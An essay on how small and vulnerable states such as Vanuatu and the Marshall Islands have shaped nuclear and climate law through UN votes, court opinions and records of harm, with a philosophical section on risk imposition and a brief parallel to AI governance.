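# Small and vulnerable states as moral leaders in nuclear and climate diplomacy, and the AI parallel

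## The states, the courts and the question about AI

Small states have had more say over international rules on nuclear weapons and climate change than their populations, economies or armies would suggest. Many of the most active are island countries harmed by fallout from other countries' bomb tests or by rising seas they did little to cause. Their governments have responded to that harm by bringing lawsuits, securing treaty clauses and seeking votes at the United Nations (UN). On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a climate resolution led by Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, by 141 votes to 8, according to the UN's *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. The United States, which has roughly a thousand times as many people, voted against it. The Trump administration had earlier urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the text,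 according to an Associated Press report published in Island Times, *UN votes to support action on climate change despite U.S. opposition* (2026).

It is much less certain that states without advanced artificial intelligence (AI) of their own could lead on limits to it in the same way. The nuclear and climate campaigns are the closest precedents, and six countries recur in them. *David and Goliath* (Ugboaja, 2017) recounts that the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Britain and the United States also tested nuclear weapons in what is now Kiribati. Vanuatu led the campaign that took climate change to the International Court of Justice. Tuvalu, where the land averages two metres above the sea, helped to open a second legal route through the law of the sea. Palau often speaks for other islands, and Barbados, the only one of the six outside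 the Pacific, was among the countries that took up the issue of AI in 2026. Vanuatu, the most populous, had 327,777 people in 2024, according to FRED's *Population, Total for Vanuatu* (2025), while Tuvalu has about 10,000. Together the six have fewer than a million people.

### Small, vulnerable and non-developer states

There is no agreed threshold for calling a state small. The broadest group to use the label is the Forum of Small States, an informal caucus at the UN. It admits countries of 10 million people or fewer and lets them stay if they later outgrow the limit, as Singapore's foreign minister explained in *Introductory remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2012). The Forum has 108 members, so by its standard more than half of the UN's 193 members are small states.

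Vulnerability concerns how badly an outside shock can hurt a country and how well the country can recover. Diplomats often use the UN's list of small island developing states (SIDS) as shorthand for it, but the list is a loose guide. The United Nations' *Five year review of the Mauritius Strategy* acknowledges that SIDS has no accepted definition and that countries in practice select themselves. The United Nations' *Small Island Developing States* page names 39 of them, including all six countries above but also Guyana and Suriname, which are on the South American mainland, and Singapore, which is rich. Of the six, only Kiribati and Tuvalu are also on the UN's list of least developed countries. The UN has developed a Multidimensional Vulnerability Index for donors who want a measurement. OACPS's *Improving the Management and Sustainable Use of Marine and Coastal Resources* describes one of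 its two parts as the risk that repeated outside shocks will hold back a country's development.

A non-developer state has no company or laboratory that builds frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a state can be large or small, rich or poor. Singapore, which has about six million people and one of the highest incomes in the world, builds no frontier models. Neither does Kenya, which has more than 50 million people and is not on the island list. Both countries, along with Barbados, the Marshall Islands and Palau, were in the core group that prepared the 2026 climate resolution with Vanuatu, according to *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

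These distinctions affect which arguments a government can make. The Marshall Islands, unlike Singapore, can point to what nuclear testing did to its people. But the Marshall Islands, Singapore and Kenya can all object that foreign companies expose their citizens to AI risks without asking them. Nearly every country is a non-developer state, so these states could form a large majority, but they have very little else in common.

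### One vote each, and no power to command

Small size matters least in the General Assembly, where Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives each member one vote. Palau, which had 17,695 people in 2024 according to Georank's *Population in Barbados compared to Palau*, has as many votes as China. The World Bank's *Pacific Island Countries* puts the combined population of its 11 Pacific island members at about 2.3 million, and those countries hold 11 of the Assembly's 193 votes.

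Most resolutions pass by a simple majority of members present and voting. Recommendations on peace and security, the admission of members, the budget and a few other matters need two thirds. Under the Assembly's rules an abstention does not count as a vote, so if a large state persuades a supporter to abstain, the resolution loses a Yes vote but the No count stays the same. Kiribati was one of 16 members that did not vote at all on the climate resolution, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), which gives no reasons. A country that falls two full years behind on its UN dues loses its vote unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay.

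The Assembly can only make recommendations, except on internal matters such as the budget. The 15-member Security Council can bind member states, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. These five are also the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so the Council cannot impose a nuclear limit that any of them opposes. Two of them, the United States and China, are also home to the leading AI developers.

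### The two courts

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the UN's principal court. It handles disputes between states and requests for legal advice (UN News, 2024).

A dispute between states is a contentious case. Only states can take part, and the Court can hear the claim only if both sides have consented to its jurisdiction. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, states can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by filing a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance towards any other state that has done the same. The Marshall Islands filed a declaration on 24 April 2013, covering disputes that arose after 17 September 1991 (International Court of Justice, *Marshall Islands*, 2013). A year later it sued all nine nuclear-armed states, only three of which had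 accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

A judgment of the International Court of Justice is final, but it binds only the parties, and only in that case. If the loser ignores it, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which may choose not to act. A permanent member that loses can therefore veto enforcement of the judgment against it, as the United States did in 1986 after Nicaragua won a case against it.

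An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question. There is no defendant, so no state's consent is needed. A single state cannot request an opinion. The General Assembly and the Security Council can put any legal question to the Court, and other UN bodies can ask about their own field of work if the Assembly has authorised them. Every state entitled to appear before the Court may then submit its views. The opinion is not binding, though UN Guyana's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) says such opinions have "significant legal and moral authority". This route appeals to small states because each has the same vote in the Assembly as a great power, and with enough votes they can get the Court to rule on the duties of states that would never agree to a lawsuit.

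The second court is the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, which interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention has 170 parties, according to the Tribunal's *Jurisdiction*. The United States is not one of them. Consent works differently here because a state that joins the convention accepts in advance that another party can bring it to binding settlement over most disputes about the text, with listed exceptions. The case may go to the Tribunal, the ICJ or arbitrators, depending on what the two sides have chosen.

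The Tribunal can also give advisory opinions, and the threshold for requesting one is far lower than at the ICJ. Its rules require an international agreement that relates to the convention's purposes and specifically provides for such a request. Two states can make such an agreement. Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed one in 2021, and their climate question reached the Tribunal the following year. Some governments dispute that the convention allows the Tribunal to give advisory opinions in this way. An opinion usually takes about two years.

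### Two meanings of standing

Legal standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Diplomatic standing is a state's ability to be heard, set agendas and gather support beyond what its size would suggest. A government can have either without the other, as the Marshall Islands' nuclear lawsuits illustrate. Alongside its ICJ cases, the country sued the US government in a federal court in San Francisco, which dismissed the claim in 2015 for lack of standing. Ugboaja reports that in the same year its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, received the Right Livelihood Award for the campaign, and Desmond Tutu and 83 other public figures signed a letter in support.

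A state also needs more than legal standing for a court to hear its case. In 2016 the ICJ dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found no existing dispute between the parties, which is a separate requirement. Awards and open letters are weak evidence of diplomatic standing because they require nothing of the nuclear-armed states. Better evidence is a vote that another government would have preferred not to cast, or a treaty clause that a powerful state tried and failed to keep out.

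### Explanations of influence without power

Scholars and diplomats have offered four main explanations for how weak states get results, and most successful campaigns fit more than one.

Norm entrepreneurship means persuading other governments to regard some conduct as unacceptable before any rule forbids it. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the standard account in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). In their model, early advocates win over governments one at a time until a critical mass has adopted the norm, after which others follow largely because they want to be seen as respectable members of the group. The advocates need little money and no army, so the idea suits small states well. But Finnemore and Sikkink also held that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, however many others adopt it. That condition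 is a difficulty for norms on both nuclear weapons and AI.

Coalition building is the most visible of the four. The Forum of Small States began with 16 countries in 1992. In remarks for the Forum's thirtieth anniversary, Singapore's foreign minister called multilateralism "the only game in town for us" (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). In climate talks, small states' main coalition is the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), the negotiating bloc of island and low-lying countries. Blocs add votes and save labour. After the May 2026 vote, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, Tuvalu endorsed statements that Palau had made for AOSIS, the Solomon Islands for the Pacific Islands Forum and Fiji for the Pacific's small island developing states. But every new partner can ask for something to be removed from the text. Blocs also split, as when 55 members of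 the Forum of Small States formed a separate Small States Group in 2023 to push middle-ground positions in one polarised UN negotiation, according to *Small States*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The third explanation is that small states specialize. A foreign ministry with a few dozen officials cannot follow everything the UN does, so it picks one or two subjects and stays with them for decades, while larger countries rotate their diplomats through those subjects. Its officials may come to know the drafting history better than anyone else at the negotiations. This helps most in technical negotiations, where the state that arrives with workable text has an advantage. Specializing also makes a country dependent on a handful of individuals.

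Campaigners first explain these states' influence by the moral authority that comes from having suffered harm. Vanuatu's ambassador, Odo Tevi, told the Assembly in May 2026 that those carrying the heaviest burden are often those who "contributed least to the problem". Ugboaja makes a similar case for the Marshall Islands and points out that its lawsuits asked for no reparations, which made it harder to dismiss them as self-interested. But suffering cannot be the whole explanation, because many people have suffered grave harm without getting a hearing at the UN. It seems to give a state influence when its government also has the votes or the lawyers to press its case.

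It is hard to judge how much weight to give any of these, because writers on the subject tend to pick cases that went well. Asia News Network's *New book edited by Tommy Koh* (2022) describes a collection of 40 essays from 29 small countries, subtitled *Size Is Not Destiny*, with contributions on Costa Rica's environmental leadership and Qatar's airline. Such collections show that small states can succeed, but not how often they try and fail.

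### AI, and the order of a campaign

Companies in the United States, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable AI models, and Chinese developers are their nearest rivals. These models also affect other countries, since people almost everywhere can use them over the internet. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers or plan a biological attack, the damage can occur in a country whose government had no part in the decision to train or release the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Businesses and public services in non-developer states also come to depend on systems whose owners answer to foreign regulators. Of the four explanations above, moral authority is the hardest to apply to AI, because no country has yet suffered harm from AI comparable to the nuclear tests at Bikini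 Atoll, and much of the case for AI limits concerns harm that has not happened.

A government that wants to turn exposure into rules has roughly this work to do, whatever the subject:

1. Record the harm, or the risk of it, in a form that opponents cannot easily wave away.
2. State the claim, which means saying who has wronged whom and under what rule.
3. Choose between a contentious case, an advisory opinion and a treaty.
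4. Build a majority for the chosen route and hold it together under pressure.
5. Judge the result by what other states did differently afterwards, and set that against the cost.

Real campaigns are less orderly. Vanuatu's began with the choice of court in 2019, when 27 law students in Port Vila lobbied Pacific governments to take climate change to the ICJ, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling, defying US and petrostates*. Vanuatu's government adopted the idea in 2021 and spent 18 months gathering support for the request, which the Assembly made in March 2023. The Marshall Islands began instead by documenting what the nuclear tests had done, which took decades.

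## How the harm of nuclear testing in the Pacific was recorded

The United States held most of the evidence about the Marshall Islands tests. It chose the sites, measured the fallout, examined the people exposed and decided which results to publish. The islanders' evidence was what they had seen and the injuries they had suffered. For such injuries to become evidence that another state must answer, someone has to link them in writing to that state's acts and submit the document to a body where the state has to reply. The Marshallese first did this in April 1954, seven weeks after the worst of the explosions, and they were still adding to the record in the autumn of 2026.

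### The tests and the fallout

American officials named Bikini Atoll, a ring of coral islands in the northern Marshall Islands, as their "final choice" of test site on 24 January 1946, and only then asked its residents to leave. This order of events comes from *Addressing the challenges and barriers* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that draws on US archives and Marshallese interviews. In March 1946 the Americans moved 167 Bikinians to Rongerik Atoll, where they reportedly starved, and in 1948 to Kwajalein and then Kili, a small island with no lagoon for fishing and no protective reef. The US government announced in 1968 that Bikini was habitable again. Some families returned, but scientists later found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies, and the families had to leave again in 1978.

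Enewetak became the second test site. Its people understood that they would be away for three to five years, according to the Marshall Islands government, but they did not return until 1980. Those from Enjebi, an island in the atoll, still cannot go home. The United States exploded 67 bombs, 44 at or near Enewetak and 23 at Bikini, with a combined power about 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

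The largest American nuclear test in the Pacific was Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb that the United States set off at Bikini on 1 March 1954. Its fallout blew over inhabited atolls to the east, including Rongelap, Utrik and Ailuk, and children played in debris that looked like snow. The Americans took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap and Utrik. They knew that people who stayed on Ailuk would receive more than the permitted dose, but never evacuated them because the effort seemed "too great" for the risk. In 1957 they declared Rongelap "perfectly safe for human habitation" and took its people home, noting that the return would supply "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The islanders left again in 1985, at their own request, because they feared the remaining radiation.

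The US government has always described the exposure as an accident caused by an unexpectedly large explosion and a sudden change of wind. But a history that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency published in 2013 concluded that the yield "was not a total surprise" and that the wind shift made no significant difference to the fallout on Rongelap and Utrik. Marshallese officials say the Americans deliberately irradiated people for Project 4.1, the US medical study of those exposed. The published evidence is at least as consistent with carelessness as with intent. OHCHR left the question open and suggested that a truth commission or similar body examine it.

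The evidence on consent is firmer. In 1995 a US government advisory committee found that doctors appeared to have "neither sought nor obtained" the Marshall Islanders' consent to medical tests and treatment, and it recommended an apology. The US government apologised to its own citizens who had been subjects of radiation experiments, but not to the Marshallese.

### Doses, cancers and testimony

The health evidence is strongest for the people nearest to Bravo. Those on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae received life-threatening doses. They vomited, developed burns where fallout touched their skin, and in later years had high rates of thyroid cancer and other thyroid disease. Doses fell steeply with distance, and the health effects on people farther away are less certain.

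In 2010 Charles Land and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute published the most complete estimate of cancers caused by fallout across the Marshall Islands. They reconstructed doses atoll by atoll and projected that fallout would cause about 170 cancers among the roughly 25,000 Marshallese alive during the testing period, or 1.6% of all cancers expected in that group. The projected share was about 55% for the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, 10% for those on Utrik and under 1% for those on the southern atolls. In 2004 the institute had given the US Senate an estimate of about 500 cancers, which the 2010 study lowered by roughly two thirds using better dose data.

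These numbers support the Marshallese complaint that Washington recognises only four affected atolls (Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik), although everyone in the country received some fallout. They also support Washington's reply that most Marshallese cancers have other causes, which is probably true. But nobody can tell which cancers the tests caused. If a court required each patient from a southern atoll to show that radiation was the more likely cause, all of them would lose, including the few whom the tests did make ill. Accepting every patient would send most of the money to people whose cancer had another origin. A government has to choose between those errors before it designs a compensation scheme, and more measurement cannot settle the choice.

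The measurements also have gaps. A nationwide radiological survey completed in 1995 reportedly analysed only 432 of about 1,200 islands in detail. The Marshall Islands has no cancer specialist or pathologist, so its doctors send patients abroad, and it lacks the staff to monitor radiation itself. It therefore relies on the government it is accusing for most of its data. The World Council of Churches' *Human rights and the legacy of nuclear testing* (2025) called for foreign funding of independent research for this reason.

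Testimony can record harm that radiation surveys would not detect. Survivors who were children on Rongelap in 1954 told OHCHR that they had to undress in front of relatives and scientists for decontamination. Other Marshallese called people from the contaminated atolls *ri-baijin*, "the irradiated". UN News reported that a UN expert who visited in 2024 heard of a "profound sense of dislocation" among people whose land is part of their identity.

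Testimony is weaker when it has to establish a medical cause. In 1983 the activist Darlene Keju told the World Council of Churches about hundreds of miscarriages, stillbirths and "jellyfish babies", born with translucent skin and no bones. Her account did much to publicize the tests abroad. But scientists have not detected inherited effects of radiation in any human population, although they have found them in other species. The Marshallese population is so small that a real effect could easily go undetected, and harm to a child exposed in the womb is different from inherited damage. Still, a government that opens with the births gives its opponent the easiest claim to dispute, whereas the Americans' own files document the evacuations, the burns and the thyroid disease.

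Survivors of nuclear testing elsewhere resent having to prove that it harmed them. Mary Dickson, an American who lived downwind of the Nevada test site, complained in December 2026 of "the burden placed on the victims to prove their suffering is real" (Karim, 2026, *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum*).

### The petition of 1954

The Marshallese could complain to the UN because their islands were not legally an American possession. After the Second World War, the UN placed Japan's former Pacific islands under trusteeship, an arrangement in which one country governed a territory on the UN's behalf and for the benefit of its people. The United States became the administering authority in 1947 and agreed to protect the islanders' health, rights and land. The Trusteeship Council, a UN body in New York, heard petitions from people in these territories.

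Eleven members of a standing committee of the Marshallese Congress and 100 other citizens signed the complaint, dated 20 April 1954. The 11 included a judge, two teachers, a medical practitioner and several businessmen. One of the teachers, Amata Kabua, later became the country's first president. The text, preserved in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), is courteous. The signatories called the American administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". They explained that they had not gathered more names because a trip around the atolls by ship took three months.

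The Marshallese petitioners described low blood counts, burns, nausea and hair loss among the people of Rongelap and Utrik, and the removal of one community after another from its land. They asked the UN to stop the tests. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the world's well-being and could not be held elsewhere, they wanted evacuation before each explosion, safety instruction, money set aside for lost property, and training for Marshallese health workers. They added that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger had they known not to drink the water after radioactive dust settled on it.

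The petition was hard to fault as evidence because the petitioners wrote it within weeks of the event, named the symptoms and made claims that any visiting doctor could have checked, but the Council sent no doctor. On 13 July the American representative assured members that everyone exposed was "now restored to health" and that nobody would lose their home permanently. Two days later the Council adopted the resolution listed in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from the Marshallese people (T/PET.10/28)* (1954), which recommended that the United States take precautions if it considered more tests necessary. The vote was nine to three, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, Press' *U.N. APPROVES U.S. TESTS* (1954). By then the United States had exploded another bomb, Castle Nectar, in the week after the UN received the petition.

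The Council's membership made a stronger reply unlikely. Under the UN Charter, countries that administered trust territories held half its seats. The United States, the subject of the complaint, was one of them and supplied the only medical evidence. The petitioners' fallback requests for precautions may also have hurt their case, because the Council could endorse these and say it had responded. When the Marshallese petitioned again in 1956, the United States gave similar assurances and the Council reaffirmed its earlier position. The United States then conducted 49 more tests in the islands.

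The petition proves that the UN knew of the harm, a use the petitioners could not have foreseen. Diplomats recited it in the UN Human Rights Council's *Technical assistance and capacity-building to address the human rights implications* (2022), which dates the hearing to 20 August 1954. However, the Trusteeship Council's records show that the Council had adopted its reply on 15 July.

### A settlement for all claims, past and future

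The trusteeship ended on 21 October 1986, when the Compact of Free Association came into force. The Compact gives the Marshall Islands US funding and defence in return for US military rights. In section 177, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating Marshallese citizens for loss or damage from the tests. A separate agreement under that section supplied a $150 million trust fund and described the arrangement as "the full settlement of all claims, past, present and future". In return, the Marshallese gave up the right to sue the United States or its contractors over the testing programme.

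The Marshall Islands set up the Nuclear Claims Tribunal in 1987 to distribute the compensation fund. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation caused their illness if they had lived in the country during the tests and the illness was on the Tribunal's list. The Tribunal assessed claims for injuries and for damage to the four recognised atolls at more than $2.3 billion, over 15 times the fund's starting capital, but paid each claimant only a fraction of the amount assessed. OHCHR found that nobody had received full compensation and that the Tribunal had made no awards on claims from other atolls.

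Part of the gap reflects a dispute about how thorough the cleanup must be. The Tribunal calculated the cost of decontamination using the US Environmental Protection Agency's limit of 15 millirem of radiation a year, while the US Department of Energy applies a limit of 100 millirem in the Marshall Islands. Marshallese officials call this a double standard. US officials respond that the 15 millirem limit applies only until a cleanup is finished, after which the limit is 100 in the United States as well. This does not fully answer the complaint, because the contaminated atolls have never been cleaned up to the stricter level.

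The agreement included one way to reopen the settlement. The Marshall Islands could ask Congress for more compensation if it discovered losses that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that made the original terms "manifestly inadequate". The government filed such a request in 2000, citing newly declassified documents and scientific advances. The State Department concluded in 2004 that the request did not meet the criteria, and Congress had still not acted on it twenty years later. Even a request that met them would not have obliged Congress to pay anything. US courts, citing the settlement, dismissed suits by islanders in 1987 and 2009.

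The Marshallese settlement quickly brought some money, along with independence and a continuing relationship with the United States. Washington says it has provided about $850 million to affected communities, including payments before 1986, or over $1 billion adjusted for inflation, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. In exchange, the islanders gave up any later claim that better information might have supported, at a time when the United States held nearly all the information. The settlement also did not cover harm to future generations, moral damage or environmental degradation, according to UN officials quoted in Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026).

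It is debatable whether the agreement should bind the Marshallese. Voters approved it in a plebiscite, and the US government maintains that it rules out any further review. OHCHR replied that the Marshall Islands was under US authority at the time and did not have the facts. It cited the International Court of Justice, which held in 2019 that Mauritius had not freely consented to losing the Chagos Islands when it was a British colony. The comparison is useful but inexact, because Mauritius held no plebiscite on losing Chagos. No court has applied that reasoning to the Marshall Islands, which did not request such a ruling in its 2014 lawsuits over disarmament.

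### Who kept the records

The US government says it has declassified more than 10 million pages on nuclear testing and radiation experiments. It estimates that another 40 to 80 million remain to be reviewed, and that declassifying more of the records on the 67 tests would cost $100 million to $200 million. Some of the released pages are too heavily redacted to be of much use. The Compact agreements of 2024 set aside $10 million to make documents already handed over easier to use, subject to whatever conditions the US sets. The Marshall Islands has no national archive, and a Swiss foundation has helped it digitise the Tribunal's files.

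France controlled the evidence in French Polynesia even more completely. It exploded 193 nuclear devices at Moruroa and Fangataufa atolls between 1966 and 1996, in the atmosphere until 1974 and then underground. For decades French governments described the tests as clean. In 2006 France's atomic energy commission published dose estimates for the tests that had sent the most fallout over inhabited islands. In 2013, after victims' groups went to court, the defence ministry released some of the underlying records. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and the investigative outlet Disclose used those records to recalculate the doses in 2021, and concluded that the highest could have been two to ten times the official figures. They estimated that a single test in July 1974 could have exposed about 110,000 people, most of the population at the time, to doses above the threshold for compensation.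 In the summer of 2021 President Emmanuel Macron said France owed the territory "a debt" and promised to open the archives.

New calculations had raised the estimated doses in French Polynesia, but French epidemiologists estimated in 2023 that fallout accounted for only roughly 2% of thyroid cancers there. New calculations had also lowered the expected toll in the Marshall Islands. A government that bases its whole claim on one figure may therefore have a weaker case when scientists revise it.

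The harm in Kiribati is much less well documented. Britain held nine tests at Malden Island and Kiritimati in 1957 and 1958, when the islands were a British colony, and the United States held 24 more near Kiritimati in 1962. The two militaries did the monitoring and kept the results. Britain has long maintained that little fallout reached inhabited land, and no reconstruction of the islanders' radiation doses has forced it to change that account. The people of Kiritimati and the veterans who served there have mostly had to rely on their own memories, and British veterans have spent years trying to obtain their medical records. Political routes, such as the nuclear ban treaty's duty to assist victims, are therefore more promising for Kiribati than a claim that depends on doses.

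### The Human Rights Council and the call for an apology

With the courts and Congress closed to it, the Marshall Islands took its record of the harm to the UN Human Rights Council. Five Pacific states, backed by Australia, submitted a resolution in 2022 that did not demand reparations, according to Islands Business' *Marshall Islands to receive UN support over nuclear legacy*. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote on 7 October, and its main practical effect was to commission a report.

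That trade was shrewd because the United States could let a mild text pass, and two years later the UN human rights office went well beyond it, recommending that Washington release its records, consider a formal apology and consider funding full reparation. The office could also gather testimony and archive material in one UN document that other governments can cite without relying on the Marshallese government's word. But nobody has to comply, and the United States had left the Council by the time the office presented a second report on 1 October 2026. Tamil Guardian reported that the United States took no part in the debate. The Council adopted a follow-up resolution by consensus on 7 October, according to PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026), but that consensus means less because it did not include the United States, the country with the most to answer for.

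Partly for that reason, the Marshallese have turned to the UN's own part in the tests. President Hilda Heine told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the organisation was "long overdue" to apologise for and acknowledge the harm, as reported in PINA's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026). She reminded members that the UN had created the trusteeship to safeguard the Marshallese. This claim has advantages over one against Washington, because it rests on the UN's own files, needs no dose estimate and does not depend on settling whether Bravo was an accident. The 1986 settlement protects the United States and its agents, contractors and citizens, but does not name the UN. The UN's immunity from national courts makes a lawsuit against it impractical, but an apology does not require one. The Marshallese government, which still depends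 on American money, could also press this demand without confronting Washington directly.

The human rights office endorsed the idea of an apology within days and suggested that the Trusteeship Council consider it. The Council has been dormant since Palau, the last trust territory, became independent in 1994. Its remaining members are the five permanent members of the Security Council, three of which (Britain, France and the United States) tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific. No member has a veto in the Council, but if all five voted, an apology would need the support of at least one of those three. Heine made her appeal in the General Assembly, where the Pacific island states and the permanent members have one vote each.

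## When imposing a risk on others wrongs them

The United States exposed everyone on the southern atolls of the Marshall Islands to radioactive fallout without asking them, though most never developed cancer from it. Philosophers call this risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm without their agreement, whether or not the harm happens. If this wrongs only the people who later fall ill, a government has no complaint until it can count casualties and prove what caused them. The government can object much earlier if risk imposition also wrongs the people who stay healthy.

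### The argument in four steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts throwing a brick at a person from a tall building with throwing one off without checking whether anyone is below. The careless thrower intends no injury, but anyone standing below has good reason to be angry even if the brick misses them.

A government that wants to object in the same way to a foreign bomb test or power station could argue as follows:

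1. People have a moral claim that others not expose them to a serious risk without their agreement, unless there is a justification that they have good reason to accept.
2. There is such a justification only if the people exposed belong to an arrangement that is fair to them, because they impose similar risks in return, share fairly in the benefits or have a say in the decision.
3. A particular activity abroad exposes this country's people to a serious risk, and they have no such arrangement with those who run it.
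4. The activity therefore wrongs them, even if no harm follows.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Philosophers disagree mainly about the first two. A government accused of imposing the risk would usually dispute the third by saying that the danger is tiny or that everybody benefits. A diplomat also has to assume that governments may complain on their people's behalf. This is a standard assumption in international law, although a government can accept a risk that its people would have refused.

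### Whether exposure is itself a harm

Premise 1 would be easy to defend if being at risk were a kind of injury. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, tests that idea with an imaginary case. A woman plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, no bullet fires, and she never does it again. If the housemate finds out, she may be frightened and buy a lock for her door, but she might never find out. Nearly everyone thinks the shooter did something seriously wrong when she pulled the trigger. Bowen asks whether it was wrong because it harmed the housemate.

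Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that risk is harmful. As Bowen reconstructs her reasoning, people want not to be at risk, and their lives go worse when others frustrate that desire. Bowen replies that people normally want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. He compares this to a man who hopes for snow so that he can ski, and who gains nothing from the snow if he never goes skiing. Likewise, a risk that causes no injury frustrates a desire that mattered only as a means of avoiding injury. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based account but concedes that it is "widely unpopular".

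Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that people put at risk lose autonomy, the ability to choose among worthwhile options. Someone who lays a trap takes away the option of stepping there, even from people who never do. This account fits contaminated land well, since the people of Rongelap lost the option of living safely on their atoll, whatever happened to their health. It seems to fit less well when a catastrophe could strike anywhere, because people do not have to give up any particular place or plan. Bowen objects that playing Russian roulette on a baby or the sleeping housemate is plainly wrong, even though the baby has no autonomy to lose and the housemate was not choosing anything. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest does not affect his life in the city.

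Bowen concludes that risk is never harmful in itself, or only in a small range of cases, and that its moral importance must come from elsewhere. This weakens premise 1 less than it may seem to, because if the roulette is wrong for some reason other than harm, it is still wrong when no one is harmed.

David McCarthy argues that people have a right that others not impose risks on them, and violating that right could instead be what wrongs them. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his further suggestion that existing practices of compensation reflect a basic norm of liability for imposing risk. One practical attraction is that people can accept payment for running a risk while they are alive, but not after they have died. The difficulty is that almost everything people do puts somebody else at risk.

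### Driving, and other risks nobody wants to ban

If a woman's right not to be killed included a right that nobody raise her chance of dying, she could forbid everyone else to drive in her town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that such a strict right would make human society impossible. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) responds by giving weight to the rights of those who impose risks as well as those who bear them.

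Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that a believer in natural rights could find a threshold that allows small risks and forbids large ones. In that tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If a certain harm can violate rights however small it is, it is hard to see why a risk of harm would have to reach a minimum size. Probability also cannot be the only test. People accept railways but would jail someone who forced a passer-by to play Russian roulette, even though, with enough empty chambers, the game may be no more dangerous to the passer-by than the trains are.

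Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: ban it, allow it if the agent compensates anyone actually injured, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone exposed. A general ban would rule out even driving. Paying only the injured leaves everyone else uncompensated for their fear. Nozick imagined telling a man that someone may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if it happens. The man would spend the month jumping at noises, and would get nothing if his arm was never broken. Paying everyone exposed is fairer, but calculating and delivering millions of tiny payments would be enormously expensive.

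He settled tentatively on a principle for compensating people who lose the freedom to act. Those who stop an epileptic from driving owe him something, such as the cost of taxis, because nearly everyone drives and he suffers badly without it. Those who make a manufacturer give up a dangerous process owe it nothing if it still has other profitable ones. On that view, a country that demands limits on a hazardous industry does not have to compensate the industry first.

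Another way to justify driving is to appeal to reciprocity. Nozick credits Charles Fried with the idea of a risk pool, in which people agree to impose normal risks of death on each other because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick objected that children who die in accidents never receive that benefit. In Sven Ove Hansson's broader version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

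These replies excuse the ordinary driver, since the people she endangers mostly drive too. They are weaker when only one side endangers the other. The Marshall Islands exposed no Americans to fallout, and Tuvalu's emissions could not flood anybody. Governments that impose such risks therefore tend to appeal to shared benefits. A pedestrian who never drives still eats food delivered by lorry, and island countries use medicines and aircraft made by carbon-emitting industrial economies. Those gains should count, but a government also has to show that the island receives a fair share of them, and showing that it receives some is not enough.

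The people whom a car might hit help elect the governments that set speed limits, so they have a say in the risk, though none of them has a veto. If everyone had to agree, neighbours would block each other's cars and produce what the Stanford entry calls "a society of stalemates". Foreigners usually have neither a vote nor a hearing. Of the three conditions in premise 2, having a say probably matters most, because without it the country that imposes the risk also decides what counts as a fair exchange.

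Barbara Fried (2015) doubts that critics of cost-benefit reasoning have a coherent way to judge risky conduct without adding up gains and losses across people. Her challenge has force, because any speed limit above walking pace accepts some deaths to save time, and no one can apply terms like "serious risk" and "fair share" without numbers. Premise 2 allows such sums, except that one group's gains cannot cancel the losses of another group that had no part in the arrangement.

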